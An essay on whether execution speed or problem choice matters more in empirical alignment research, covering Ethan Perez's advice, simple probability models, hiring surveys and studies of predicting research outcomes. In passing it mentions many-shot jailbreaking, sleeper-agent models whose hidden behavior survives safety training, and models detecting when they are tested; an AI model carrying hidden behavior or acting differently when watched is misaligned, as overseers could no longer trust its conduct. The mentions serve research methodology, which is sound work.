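# "Ideas are cheap, execution is everything" as a principle for empirical alignment research

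## What Perez advises, and the case for putting execution first

Empirical alignment research uses experiments, mostly on large language models, to find out whether AI systems do what people intend and to test ways of making them do so. A researcher prompts or trains a model, measures its behavior, changes something and measures again. One project might test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Another might test whether safety training can remove a harmful behavior that the researchers planted in the model. The experiments can take anywhere from ten minutes in a chat window to weeks of computing.

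Empirical alignment researchers disagree about what limits their work. Some think plausible ideas are plentiful and the people who test them quickly and well get the results, a view summed up as "ideas are cheap, execution is everything". Others think the choice of problem determines the value of research, so fast work on the wrong problem is worth little.

The dispute is easy to misunderstand because people use its main terms loosely. An *idea* here is a specific proposal for a method or an experiment, as distinct from the problem it addresses. For example, "train the model to criticize its own answers" is an idea for addressing the problem that people can't check the answers of a model that knows more than they do. *Execution* is all the work needed to turn an idea into a trustworthy result, from designing and coding experiments to running, debugging and interpreting them. *Problem selection*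 is deciding which question or research direction to work on. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines *research taste* as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". More exactly, it is the ability to judge, before running any experiments, which problems matter and which ideas will work.

The slogan comes from the start-up world. In *An email I will never open*, the investor Chris Sacca says he archives any email that opens with an idea for revolutionizing an industry, and explains why with a line he had been repeating for years: "Ideas are cheap. Execution is everything." *Doerr: "Ideas are easy. Execution is everything."* (Kerr, 2015), reported from a conference in San Francisco, gives a nearly identical version from the venture capitalist John Doerr. Derek Sivers's essay *Ideas are just a multiplier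 of execution* was already drawing comments in July 2009. Sacca calls ideas cheap because every human being can churn them out, whereas the argument in alignment research is that there are many reasonable ideas and nobody can tell which of them will work.

### Perez and his criteria

Ethan Perez, a research lead at the AI company Anthropic, has set out that argument in the most practical detail. His list of past work includes automated red teaming (using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave) and constitutional classifiers, which defend against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). He also mentors newcomers through MATS, a program that pairs them with established safety researchers. Much of his advice began as instructions to these collaborators.

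He collected it in a post of February 29, 2024. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, lists what his strong collaborators tend to have in common and gives each item a rough weight:

| What Perez looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Getting ideas to work quickly | 70% |
| – of which implementation speed | 45% |
| – of which ability to get things to work | 25% |
| Driving the project's direction | 20% |
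| – of which day-to-day direction | 10% |
| – of which high-level direction | 10% |
| Communicating ideas clearly | 5% |
| Other, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

Ideally, a supervisor and a collaborator agree on an idea one day, and the collaborator reports the next day whether it worked. There should be enough results that an hour-long weekly meeting feels too short to go through them all.

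The slogan does not appear in Perez's post, and it is cruder than what he says there. The 70% covers more than speed, and more than execution in the narrow sense. Under "ability to get things to work" Perez includes coming up with good things to try and predicting which ones will succeed, which is research taste on a small scale. Under implementation speed he includes designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea, which also takes judgment. The table shows that he puts much more weight on turning a given idea into a result than on deciding where the project should go, not that execution matters three and a half times as much as judgment.

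Perez also limits the weights to highly experimental work on language models, and he explicitly excludes interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The weights vary with a person's role on the team. They lean further toward execution for junior collaborators, because Perez has often scoped those projects and is setting the direction himself. The post is about how to do research once there is a project. He writes that choosing the project is "also important but orthogonal".

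His later writing takes the same position. In January 2025 he and John Hughes, an independent researcher and former mentee, published *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, a follow-up on tools and working habits. They repeat the 70% figure and present their tools as ways to raise "experimental velocity". The slogan does not appear in that post either. As of November 2026, MATS's *Anthropic* page, which covers Perez and about a dozen colleagues who mentor jointly, describes the fellow they want as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly".

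### Why many attempts

Perez makes the core argument in a short passage on hard work. Perez writes that experimental work on language models often involves many reasonable-sounding ideas, and it is unclear which will work, so a researcher needs "a lot of shots on goal". The first idea that works may be the fifth or the twentieth on the list. Running many experiments and tinkering a lot therefore helps, in many cases more than being smart or knowledgeable.

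A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one idea in twenty works ($p$ = 5%), a researcher who tries five ideas has a 23% chance of finding one that works. A researcher who tries twenty equally good ideas has a 64% chance.

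Suppose instead that the first researcher still makes only five attempts but chooses them better, so that each has a 20% chance of success. His chance of at least one success is then 67%, so quadrupling the success rate does about as much as quadrupling the number of attempts. This is because, when $p$ is small, the formula is close to $1-e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product of $n$ and $p$. Speed and judgment are therefore near substitutes, and anyone who wants to put speed first has to argue that $n$ is easier to raise than $p$.

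Perez makes two arguments that bear on this. The first, from his reply to a comment on his post, is that language models improve so fast that empirical work on them has far more "low-hanging fruit" than almost any other area of research. The commenter had described the "swamp", the state of needing one particular technique to work when every way of applying it has failed. Perez answered that a language-model researcher should rarely be in one, since being stuck probably means that the easy results on that problem are gone while easy results remain elsewhere. In terms of the formula, each new generation of models adds untried ideas with a decent $p$, so a fast researcher does not run out of things worth trying.

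Perez's other argument is that attempts improve later attempts. People who run many experiments get better at choosing the next one and at running the right version first time, which he calls a "rich get richer effect". If $p$ starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point with each attempt, five attempts give a 27% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 87%. The half point is invented, but if practice builds judgment at all, speed raises $p$ as well as $n$. Me-too researchers and pioneers both seem to see this as a reason to start early, and it is probably the best reason for a beginner to put speed first.

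The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a whole approach is hopeless, and that if it isn't, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average is still 5% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success is now 20% with five attempts and 44% with twenty, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts are made. Brando Miranda, who teaches research skills at Stanford, addresses this case by pairing velocity with "vectoring", which means finding the biggest uncertainty in a project and reducing it first. "Pick the wrong vector and velocity does not save you," Miranda (2026) writes, though he adds that moving too slowly on the right one also kills the project.

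### Cheapest test first

Perez advises making each attempt as quick as possible, so that less time is lost on the wasted ones. He takes the principle from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who argues in *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) that researchers should reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. In practice, this means starting with the parts of a project that reveal the most per unit of time.

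Suppose a project has two parts that must both succeed. One takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success; the other takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher starts with the short part, it has a 10% chance of failing and saving her four hours, an average saving of 24 minutes. If she starts with the long part, it has a 60% chance of failing and saving her half an hour, an average of 18 minutes. So she should start with the short part, even though the long one is much more likely to fail. If the long part took only two hours, she should start with that instead.

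Steinhardt also gives a version for failures that can surface at any point during a task. A task with success probability $p$ and duration $T$ then has a failure rate of $\ln(1/p)/T$, and the task with the highest rate goes first. For the two parts above, the rates are about 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, which puts the long part slightly ahead. He warns that such numbers are guesses in practice. The larger gain comes from "de-risking", or looking for a quick test of whether a part can work at all before trying to complete it. For example, someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before building the whole thing.

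For language models Perez turns this into a fixed order of steps, and he wants a very strong reason before anyone skips one:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, and rewrite the prompt whenever the model makes a mistake.
2. Add between one and ten ideal examples to the prompt by hand. If that helps, find a source of labeled data and put in as many examples as fit.
3. Try best-of-N sampling: have the model answer N times and let a second model pick the best answer. An N of 8 is all right and 100 is great.
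4. Fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of the desired behavior. This brings in settings such as the learning rate, which can take some work to get right.
5. Use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good outputs. This is generally a last resort, because it needs more time, more computing and more complicated code.

The early steps are useful even when the project will end in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling shows what highly rewarded answers look like without any training, so researchers can spot a badly specified reward in an afternoon instead of after a long training run. Perez estimates that testing ideas in the quickest way available can yield ten or more times as much information per unit of time.

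Once a project is under way, Perez advises running an experiment each night, reading the results in the morning, and using the day to choose and implement the next one. An experiment that the researcher runs often should therefore take no more than about 16 hours, and Perez thinks that anything longer is "almost never worth it". To stay under that limit, he suggests using a smaller model, shortening the prompt, generating less text, or testing on 1,000 examples instead of the full set. In an interview that spring, he called a loop of more than a day a red flag for a project. The overnight loop allows about twenty rounds in a working month, while experiments that take four days each allow five. These are the two cases in the arithmetic above, which gave 64% and 23%.

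### What care adds to speed

A fast experiment that gives the wrong answer is worse than none. This can happen when a mistake in the implementation makes a good idea fail. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's 2025 post gave the examples of trying only one learning rate, leaving out the official prompt format that a model expects, and giving up on fine-tuning after fewer than a thousand examples. Such mistakes may produce a low score but no error message, so the researcher drops the idea. If sloppy work hides half of all real successes, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes 2.5%, and the chance of seeing at least one success in twenty attempts falls from 64% to 40%. Steinhardt makes a related point, that a researcher has usually tried only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of an approach, so she has little basis for concluding that it doesn't work unless she knows why her attempt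 failed.

Testing more ideas also raises the chance of the opposite error, which is mistaking a bad idea for a good one. Suppose that none of twenty ideas works, but each experiment has a 5% chance of showing an improvement through luck or a bug. The same formula gives a 64% chance that at least one idea will look like a success. If one idea in twenty works, about half of the apparent successes will be false. Small test sets make this worse. Perez accepts as few as 300 examples for quick work, and at that size a measured accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points either way. With 1,000 examples, the margin is about three points. Tests of this size can detect large effects but not small ones, so a fast researcher needs to know which kind she is looking for and to rerun any experiment that looks successful.

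Hughes and Perez handle the tension by splitting projects into two modes. In de-risk mode, they try to answer an important question quickly, and rough code in a notebook is good enough. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, in a notebook of about 50 lines. If an idea holds up, the project moves to extended mode, with structured code, tests and colleagues who review each other's changes. Reviews have caught many bugs in their projects, and a single bug can mean rerunning days or weeks of results. Before any experiment, they also spend a few minutes asking what result they expect, whether learning it would be useful, and whether they are changing too many things at once. Asking these questions is a large part of what people call taste.

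### Is speed easier to learn?

Since more attempts and better attempts are worth about the same, the case for putting execution first depends on which a researcher can improve more easily. Perez says he was bad at implementation speed about six months into doing research and improved a lot with practice. He thinks most people can reach a good or very good level on his criteria in 6 to 18 months, and that practice matters more than talent for many of them. This is one supervisor's impression of people he selected, and it covers the criteria for direction as well as those for speed, so he does not claim that speed is easier to learn. Speed is plausibly easier, though, because a researcher can see every day how fast she worked but may wait a year or more to learn whether she chose a good research direction.

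Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor, who works on interpretability, takes the opposite view on teaching but arrives at much the same priority. He says on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page that it is somewhat easier for him to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. If that is typical, execution may be the harder skill to teach, and it is still the one to look for in a newcomer, because the mentor can supply the direction. An experienced mentor can choose questions for several projects in a few hours a week, but can't run several people's experiments for them in that time. On this reading, Perez's weights make good sense for the collaborators he wrote them for, but less sense for a researcher who has no one to choose the question.

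## The case for putting the choice of problem first

In the 2024 interview mentioned above, Perez explained how he chooses research questions. He was speaking with Henry Sleight, a fellow on his team, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of scheming. A commenter objected bluntly to his account, and their exchange is the most direct confrontation between the two views.

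### How Perez chooses

Perez describes two modes of research. In the top-down mode, or *back-chaining*, he starts from a problem he wants to solve and works back to an approach. In the bottom-up mode, or *forward-chaining*, he starts from a technique or result that looks promising and figures out which problem it helps with, either along the way or afterwards.

His example of forward-chaining is a small project on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell when it is being trained or tested. He woke up wondering how models would respond to a particular question, tried it, and found the answers interesting. He had read a little about why people cared about the topic but had never ranked it against others. When he works this way, he writes up a day's worth of experiments with a short motivation, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their reactions to decide whether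 to continue. He therefore runs experiments before he has worked out a theory of impact, and a bad choice wastes a few hours of his time.

Sleight asked whether this works only for someone with good intuitions about alignment. Perez thought the question was fair but denied having "particularly strong or great alignment intuitions". He knows roughly which areas other people consider relevant, and he works at Anthropic among colleagues who are drawn to interesting problems. He relies on the people around him for much of his judgment about what matters, which works well only if they are right.

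Most of his projects combine the modes. He chose adversarial robustness (making models hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks) top-down, because companies need to solve it before they release much more capable models. But he used early results to choose between retraining the model, monitoring its use and examining its internals. He considers forward-chaining less useful in areas where others have already found the easy results.

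Perez also concedes that heavy experimentation suits conceptual work less well. One example is research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. The hard part is deciding which flaw is worth demonstrating, and an experiment can't settle that. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what to build for the sleeper agents project, which found that safety training sometimes fails to remove hidden behavior. Perez adds that junior researchers will probably do worse with pure forward-chaining unless a mentor supplies the direction. He still ended by calling the approach underrated, because many newcomers spend a month or more reading critiques when they could fine-tune a model in an hour.

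### Would someone else have done it?

A commenter under the transcript on the Alignment Forum argued that people should not follow Perez's example in choosing projects. As the commenter understood it, Perez's method is to start from whatever seems quick and easy and work forward, while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter expected this method to produce publications reliably but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact".

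*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, for example, so mathematics would have had it fairly soon even if one of them had never lived. The commenter thinks easy projects on popular topics also have little counterfactual impact, because someone else would have done something similar and the results rarely change how people think about AI or build it.

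This argument is about what to expect from the method, and the commenter doesn't check it against Perez's papers. It also assumes that if people are talking about an idea, someone will soon carry it out, which is doubtful. In the interview, Perez says that people often discuss an area of alignment for a long time without anyone turning it into an experiment. He adds in his reply to the comment that he thinks some fairly promising agendas get little or no execution, so a person who works fast and well could double the amount of good work on one of them.

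He added that people should not use his approach if they think the existing agendas are poor or already get more work than they deserve, or if they dislike his research. He noted that back-chaining is the standard view on the forum and that he uses it too, for example with sleeper agents. He guessed that part of the disagreement is over whether the bottleneck in alignment is ideas and agendas or execution.

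Perez does consider what others would do without him. When another group is working on something similar, he suggests a 30-minute call to learn their approach. If they are working on exactly the same problem and have made progress, he would join them or move to another area. But he thinks the problems almost always differ somewhat. The commenter presumably thinks such differences are often too small to matter. Neither offers a count of how often two groups produce the same result, so this factual part of the dispute remains open.

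### Adding the worth of the problem

The earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts gave a chance of success but left out what success is worth. Let $V$ be the worth of solving the problem. With $n$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the expected value is

$$V \times \left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

The simplest argument for putting the choice of problem first is that the chance of success can't exceed 100%, while one problem can be worth ten or a hundred times as much as another. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a slow researcher who makes five attempts on a problem with $V$ = 10 has a 23% chance of solving it and an expected value of 2.3. A fast researcher who makes twenty attempts on a problem with $V$ = 1 has a 64% chance but an expected value of 0.64. More speed can't make up the difference, since even certain success on the smaller problem is worth only 1.

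The comparison assumes that the important problem is no harder than the other one. If each attempt on it has a 1% chance instead of 5%, five attempts are worth 0.49 and the fast researcher does better. The formula can also account for the commenter's objection. If someone else would have solved the problem with probability $q$, the researcher's contribution is multiplied by $1-q$. With $q$ at 75%, the 2.3 falls to 0.58, which is less than the small problem's 0.64 if nobody else would have worked on that one.

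$V$ is also the hardest term to estimate. A researcher learns something about $p$ every time she runs an experiment, but she may never learn what solving the problem would have been worth. In the example, the important problem is the better choice only if it is worth at least 2.8 times as much as the other. Someone who thinks it is worth 10 times as much when it is really worth twice as much will choose wrongly, and errors of that size seem likely for research on AI systems that don't exist yet. Perez often circulates a two-page plan before committing to a project, which partly guards against such errors. He says the most useful comment is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely.

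The best-known argument for attending to $V$ is *You and Your Research* (2008), the transcript of a March 1986 talk in which the mathematician Richard Hamming asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. At Bell Labs, where he had spent thirty years, he used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later which important problems they were working on. He concluded that scientists who don't work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, and that most spend nearly all their time on problems they don't expect to matter.

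For Hamming, an important problem also had to be open to attack. He excluded time travel and antigravity, which would change the world, because nobody had a reasonable way to work on them. He advised scientists to keep ten or twenty important problems in mind and to drop everything else when a way to attack one appeared. Perez's methods fit this advice, because a researcher who tries every new model as it comes out is well placed to notice a new line of attack if she keeps such a list. Hamming also believed that effort compounds, so that a scientist who works slightly harder than an equally able colleague ends up far more productive.

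One reply to Hamming's lunchtime question is that a scientist should follow her comparative advantage and work where she can contribute most, which may not be on a famous problem. Suppose a piece of general knowledge raises the chance of solving each of 2,000 important problems by a tenth of a percentage point. Few people would call finding it an important problem, yet it adds two solved problems in expectation. Better tools for running experiments could have a similar effect. $V$ still belongs in the calculation, but a problem's reputation can be a poor guide to it.

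### Problems that are hard to explain or fund

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT argues that the most important technical problems tend to be "illegible", meaning hard to state and hard for others to recognize as problems. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board.) People who work on these problems are therefore less likely to get funding, jobs, mentors and collaborators. A basic question such as what values are has had very little serious investigation. On this view, researchers who stick to neat empirical or mathematical questions choose them because they are easier to study, even if the important problems are elsewhere. If this is right, researchers can't safely rely on their colleagues' judgment about what to work on, because the problems people talk about most tend not to be the most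 important.

In the discussion below the post, TsviBT compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. Most current work would then be like drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and drawing them faster would not help much. The difficulty is that TsviBT doesn't know which research would lead to a rocket and doesn't think anyone else does. The post presents itself as strongly worded advice without evidence or justification. A problem can have an enormous $V$ and still be a bad choice if no attempt on it has a real chance of succeeding, which was Hamming's point about antigravity.

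In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) goes further and argues that $V$ can be negative. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but they may well deploy it despite a problem they don't understand. Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it and should have the highest priority.

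If Dai is right, fast execution on a popular problem could do harm. But the argument depends on leaders holding back until they have solved the problems they can see. It also treats those problems as separate from the less obvious ones. Dai attributes a counterargument to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. In this view, work on the obvious problems of current models can build the knowledge and skills needed for the less obvious ones. The case for forward-chaining depends on something like this being true, and it is plausible for at least some problems. For instance, researchers often need a well-executed experiment to show policymakers a danger that few people take seriously.

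### Dividing the credit

Some researchers who say "ideas are cheap" still guard their own closely and worry that a rival will "scoop" them by publishing first. This suggests that they think some ideas are worth much more than others. But the fear makes most sense when a researcher can carry out the idea herself and would lose credit for the finished work. It is weak evidence that an idea has much value to someone who can't execute it.

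The Statement on AI Risk, a public warning signed by over 100 AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies, shows how hard it can be to separate the contribution of an idea from that of its execution. David Krueger, an AI researcher, initiated it and wrote to a couple of dozen people about the plan. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, then shaped the project and did the vast majority of the work. Krueger had wanted a letter from independent academics, so decisions made during execution changed the value of his idea. The company heads' signatures led many people to mistake the statement for corporate publicity, but they also attracted more attention and committed the signers to a public position.

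The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017) takes a middle position in a blog post that Perez recommended in his reply to the commenter. Dettmers asks who deserves credit for an idea's impact, as distinct from who had the idea first. He imagines a person who has thought of everything in deep learning but has no effect on the world because they can neither communicate nor write code. Someone who can only explain ideas, or only implement other people's, would have no effect alone either. He concludes that ideas, communication and implementation each deserve a third of the credit.

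If ideas, communication and implementation each get a third of the credit, a person's share depends on how many people have the same role. When one person supplies the ideas, 1,000 communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the first gets a third of the credit and each of the others gets one three-thousandth. If 1,000 people have ideas and only one can implement them, the implementer gets a full third. The equal split is a convention, because all three roles can be necessary without contributing equally. Dettmers's more useful point is that each person in a scarcer role has more influence, so whether ideas or execution matters more depends partly on the supply of researchers.

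### What safety teams hire for

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. They sorted researchers into three rough types. *Iterators* are strong experimenters who build fast feedback loops, and Perez is the report's central example. *Connectors* link experiments to theory and develop new research agendas. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

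Employers mostly wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted experienced ones to clear a backlog of experiments, and organizations with fewer than ten staff wanted them too. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff prioritized Amplifiers. Few employers had much interest in Connectors, although academics rated them more highly than the companies did. According to a comment from one of the people behind the 2024 report, a typical request was for fifty Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

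This supports Perez's weights as hiring advice. It is weaker evidence of which skill matters most to the field, because most small organizations exist to pursue one Connector's vision and don't need another. A reader of the report compared the question to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. By Dettmers's method, if the two roles get equal credit and there are fifty Iterators to one Connector, the Connector gets fifty times as much credit as each Iterator. Connectors are also harder to produce. MATS found that they take a long time to train, with few results along the way, and are nearly impossible to hire from outside AI safety.

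In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update. Technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experimental work. According to the update, labs are now looking for a mix of the two types, or at least for Iterators with "extreme research taste". These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has not checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The change is still notable because it comes from the employers who had wanted Iterators most.

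The same interviews suggest that judgment is already in short supply. A shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major constraint on technical organizations, so they prefer to hire researchers who can set their own direction. MATS calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive skill to cultivate". Employers also find it hard to recognize. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who executes well only under close supervision.

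## Can researchers tell in advance which ideas will work?

Employers who look for research taste assume that some people can predict which ideas will work. The argument for making many attempts assumes that nobody can tell beforehand which of several reasonable ideas will work. If that is right, the order in which a researcher tries her ideas makes no difference, and only faster testing gets her to a good one sooner. Someone who could rank ideas well could skip most of the tests. Perez's view falls between these two, since he expects researchers to get better at predicting results as they run more experiments.

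How much a researcher can skip depends on how accurate her ranking is. Suppose she has twenty ideas, exactly one of them works, and she tests them in order of preference until she finds it. If $a$ is the probability that she ranks the working idea above any given dud, then on average $19(1-a)$ duds come before it, and the expected number of tests is

$$1+19(1-a).$$

If she ranks by coin toss ($a$ = 50%), she needs 10.5 tests on average. She needs 8.6 at 60% accuracy, 5.4 at 77%, and 2.9 at 90%. So 60% accuracy saves a little under a fifth of the tests, and 77% saves about half, which is about as much time as she would save by working twice as fast.

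Since 2025, three groups of researchers have tested judgments about which ideas will work against different measures: results on benchmarks (standard scored tests), reviewers' scores for the finished project, and the opinions of other experts.

### Picking the better of two methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues gave people and models descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which would perform better. Both ideas in a pair came from the same published paper, which made the comparison reasonably fair. The winner was the idea that did better on more of that paper's benchmarks.

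Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing made the human predictions, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and the researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Majority votes within each group of five were right on 22 of 45 pairs overall, or 48.9%, about what coin tosses would give.

The best expert on each topic did better, with a combined 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues identified the best experts from their answers to these same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would score about 69% on average, so the 60% is not evidence of skill. A typical expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, which is not far above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

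The experiment used only 45 pairs, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The panels' true accuracy could be as high as 64%, which would be enough to save a researcher some work. The experts also had only nine minutes with a summary, which gave them much less information than they would have about their own projects.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. This system was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs, only seven more pairs than the experts, and that difference could be luck. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it scored 77%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the result. Scoring was stricter for models than for people, because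 a model had to pick the winner twice, once with the ideas in each order.

A system like this might rely on superficial cues, such as which method is more complicated. To check, the team used a language model to propose cues and tested 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81% on pairs where the cue favored the winner and 69% where it favored the loser. It seems to rely on such cues somewhat, but they don't explain most of its success. On a harder test of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right (63.6%), too few to rule out guessing.

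Later work supports the claim that models can learn this skill from outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1% on their test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without such training. Their best result on the test set from Wen and colleagues was 67.5%. Outside language processing, the trained models scored below 50%, about the same as GPT-5. Much of what they had learned was therefore specific to language processing.

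Newer models can do some of this without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to small machine-learning programs and then predict how each change would affect the program's score. Over 269 changes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. It was worse at predicting the size of the effect, with its predictions accounting for about half of the variation in outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, a researcher who runs only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest gets about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The study did not compare the models with humans, and each run took at most 15 minutes. The models were also asked to worsen the score with half of the changes they proposed, which probably made the direction easier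 to predict than it would be when choosing between two ideas that someone expects to work.

### Scores before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) used a broader measure of a research idea than a benchmark result. They started with ideas from an earlier study in which expert reviewers had scored written proposals from 1 to 10. Human experts had written some of the proposals, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, let them choose a topic, and randomly assigned each an idea from it. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the model.

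Each researcher spent about 100 hours on average carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. A group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from. The mean scores before and after execution were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
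|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before execution, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher on all four measures, although the differences were small enough to be chance when each idea counts once. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. One reason is that reviewers often assumed a proposed method would work. One of them wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

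An idea's overall and effectiveness scores before execution were weak predictors of the same scores afterwards. The correlation between the early and later overall scores was 0.158 among human ideas and −0.092 among AI ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.022 among human ideas and 0.172 among AI ideas. The correlation for excitement among AI ideas was −0.321, so the proposals that reviewers had found more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores after execution.

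These correlations are imprecise. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation for the overall score could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Different reviewers scored the proposals and the papers, and disagreement between reviewers lowers the correlation even if the proposals contain useful information. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model. The earlier study had asked for these because they take few resources to try. Reviewers might predict results better with a more varied set of ideas.

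Si and colleagues didn't vary execution, so their experiment doesn't show that "execution is everything", though the paper's title could be read that way. Each idea had one executor, and reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups. The scores fell because people learned more about the ideas, and the experiment can't show how much better a project would have gone with a more skilled executor. Bansal and colleagues did vary execution on a small scale, by having two AI models of very different ability implement the same 66 ideas. The results were nearly the same for 58 of them. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left choices to the implementer, and runs that one of the models botched. This suggests that the coding part of execution matters less when an idea is precise and the task is small, which is not the usual situation in alignment research.

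### Agreement among safety researchers

Neither of these experiments was mainly about AI safety, where there is often no benchmark to show which ideas work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore compared researchers' opinions with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements for about an hour per five questions, and revised their scores.

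Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people she had not talked to. Before discussion, they matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time when the researcher reported strong confidence in her judgment.

Across all judgments, agreement went from 53% before discussion to 49% after. It rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could be chance because the 68% is based on 65 comparisons. It is more certain that most preferences between these proposals were not shared. That may be partly because the proposals were similar in quality, since the team had already removed weaker ones through several rounds of automatic selection.

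To build a test for AI models, the team kept only the 92 pairs on which a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher and was strongly confident after discussion. The team estimates that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs, and on 83% of the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60%, with a margin of about ten points, and most other models were close to chance. The 77% covers only pairs on which one researcher saw a clear difference, so it doesn't show how often safety researchers can pick the better of any two proposals.

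It doesn't measure correctness either, because nobody carried out the proposals. Experts can agree and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Fifteen practitioners predicted the outcomes of 50 such tests and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Even their confident predictions were right only 49.3% of the time.

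### Two readings of the evidence

Experts in the field can't beat a coin toss at picking the better method, and a proposal's score has almost no relation to the score of the finished project. On one reading, this means a researcher with twenty plausible ideas should look for the easiest test of each instead of spending a week debating which to try first, and should give little weight to her colleagues' enthusiasm or doubts.

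The other reading is that people can judge ideas in advance, but those in these experiments hadn't had the right practice. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 77%, which shows that descriptions of ideas contain a good deal of information about which will win. Nearly all the ideas had also already passed some filter, such as publication or selection by the research team. Experts may be good at rejecting hopeless ideas even if they are bad at choosing among the rest, in which case these experiments don't measure most of what makes their judgment useful.

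It also helps to know when a prediction is reliable. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts in physics, chemistry and biology to predict the results of recent experiments. The experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy was about 5% when they rated an outcome as hard to predict without doing the experiment and about 80% when they rated it as easy. A researcher who can judge her own predictions this well could skip the tests whose results she can foresee and run the others. The A/B testers couldn't judge theirs, so we can't assume that machine learning researchers can.

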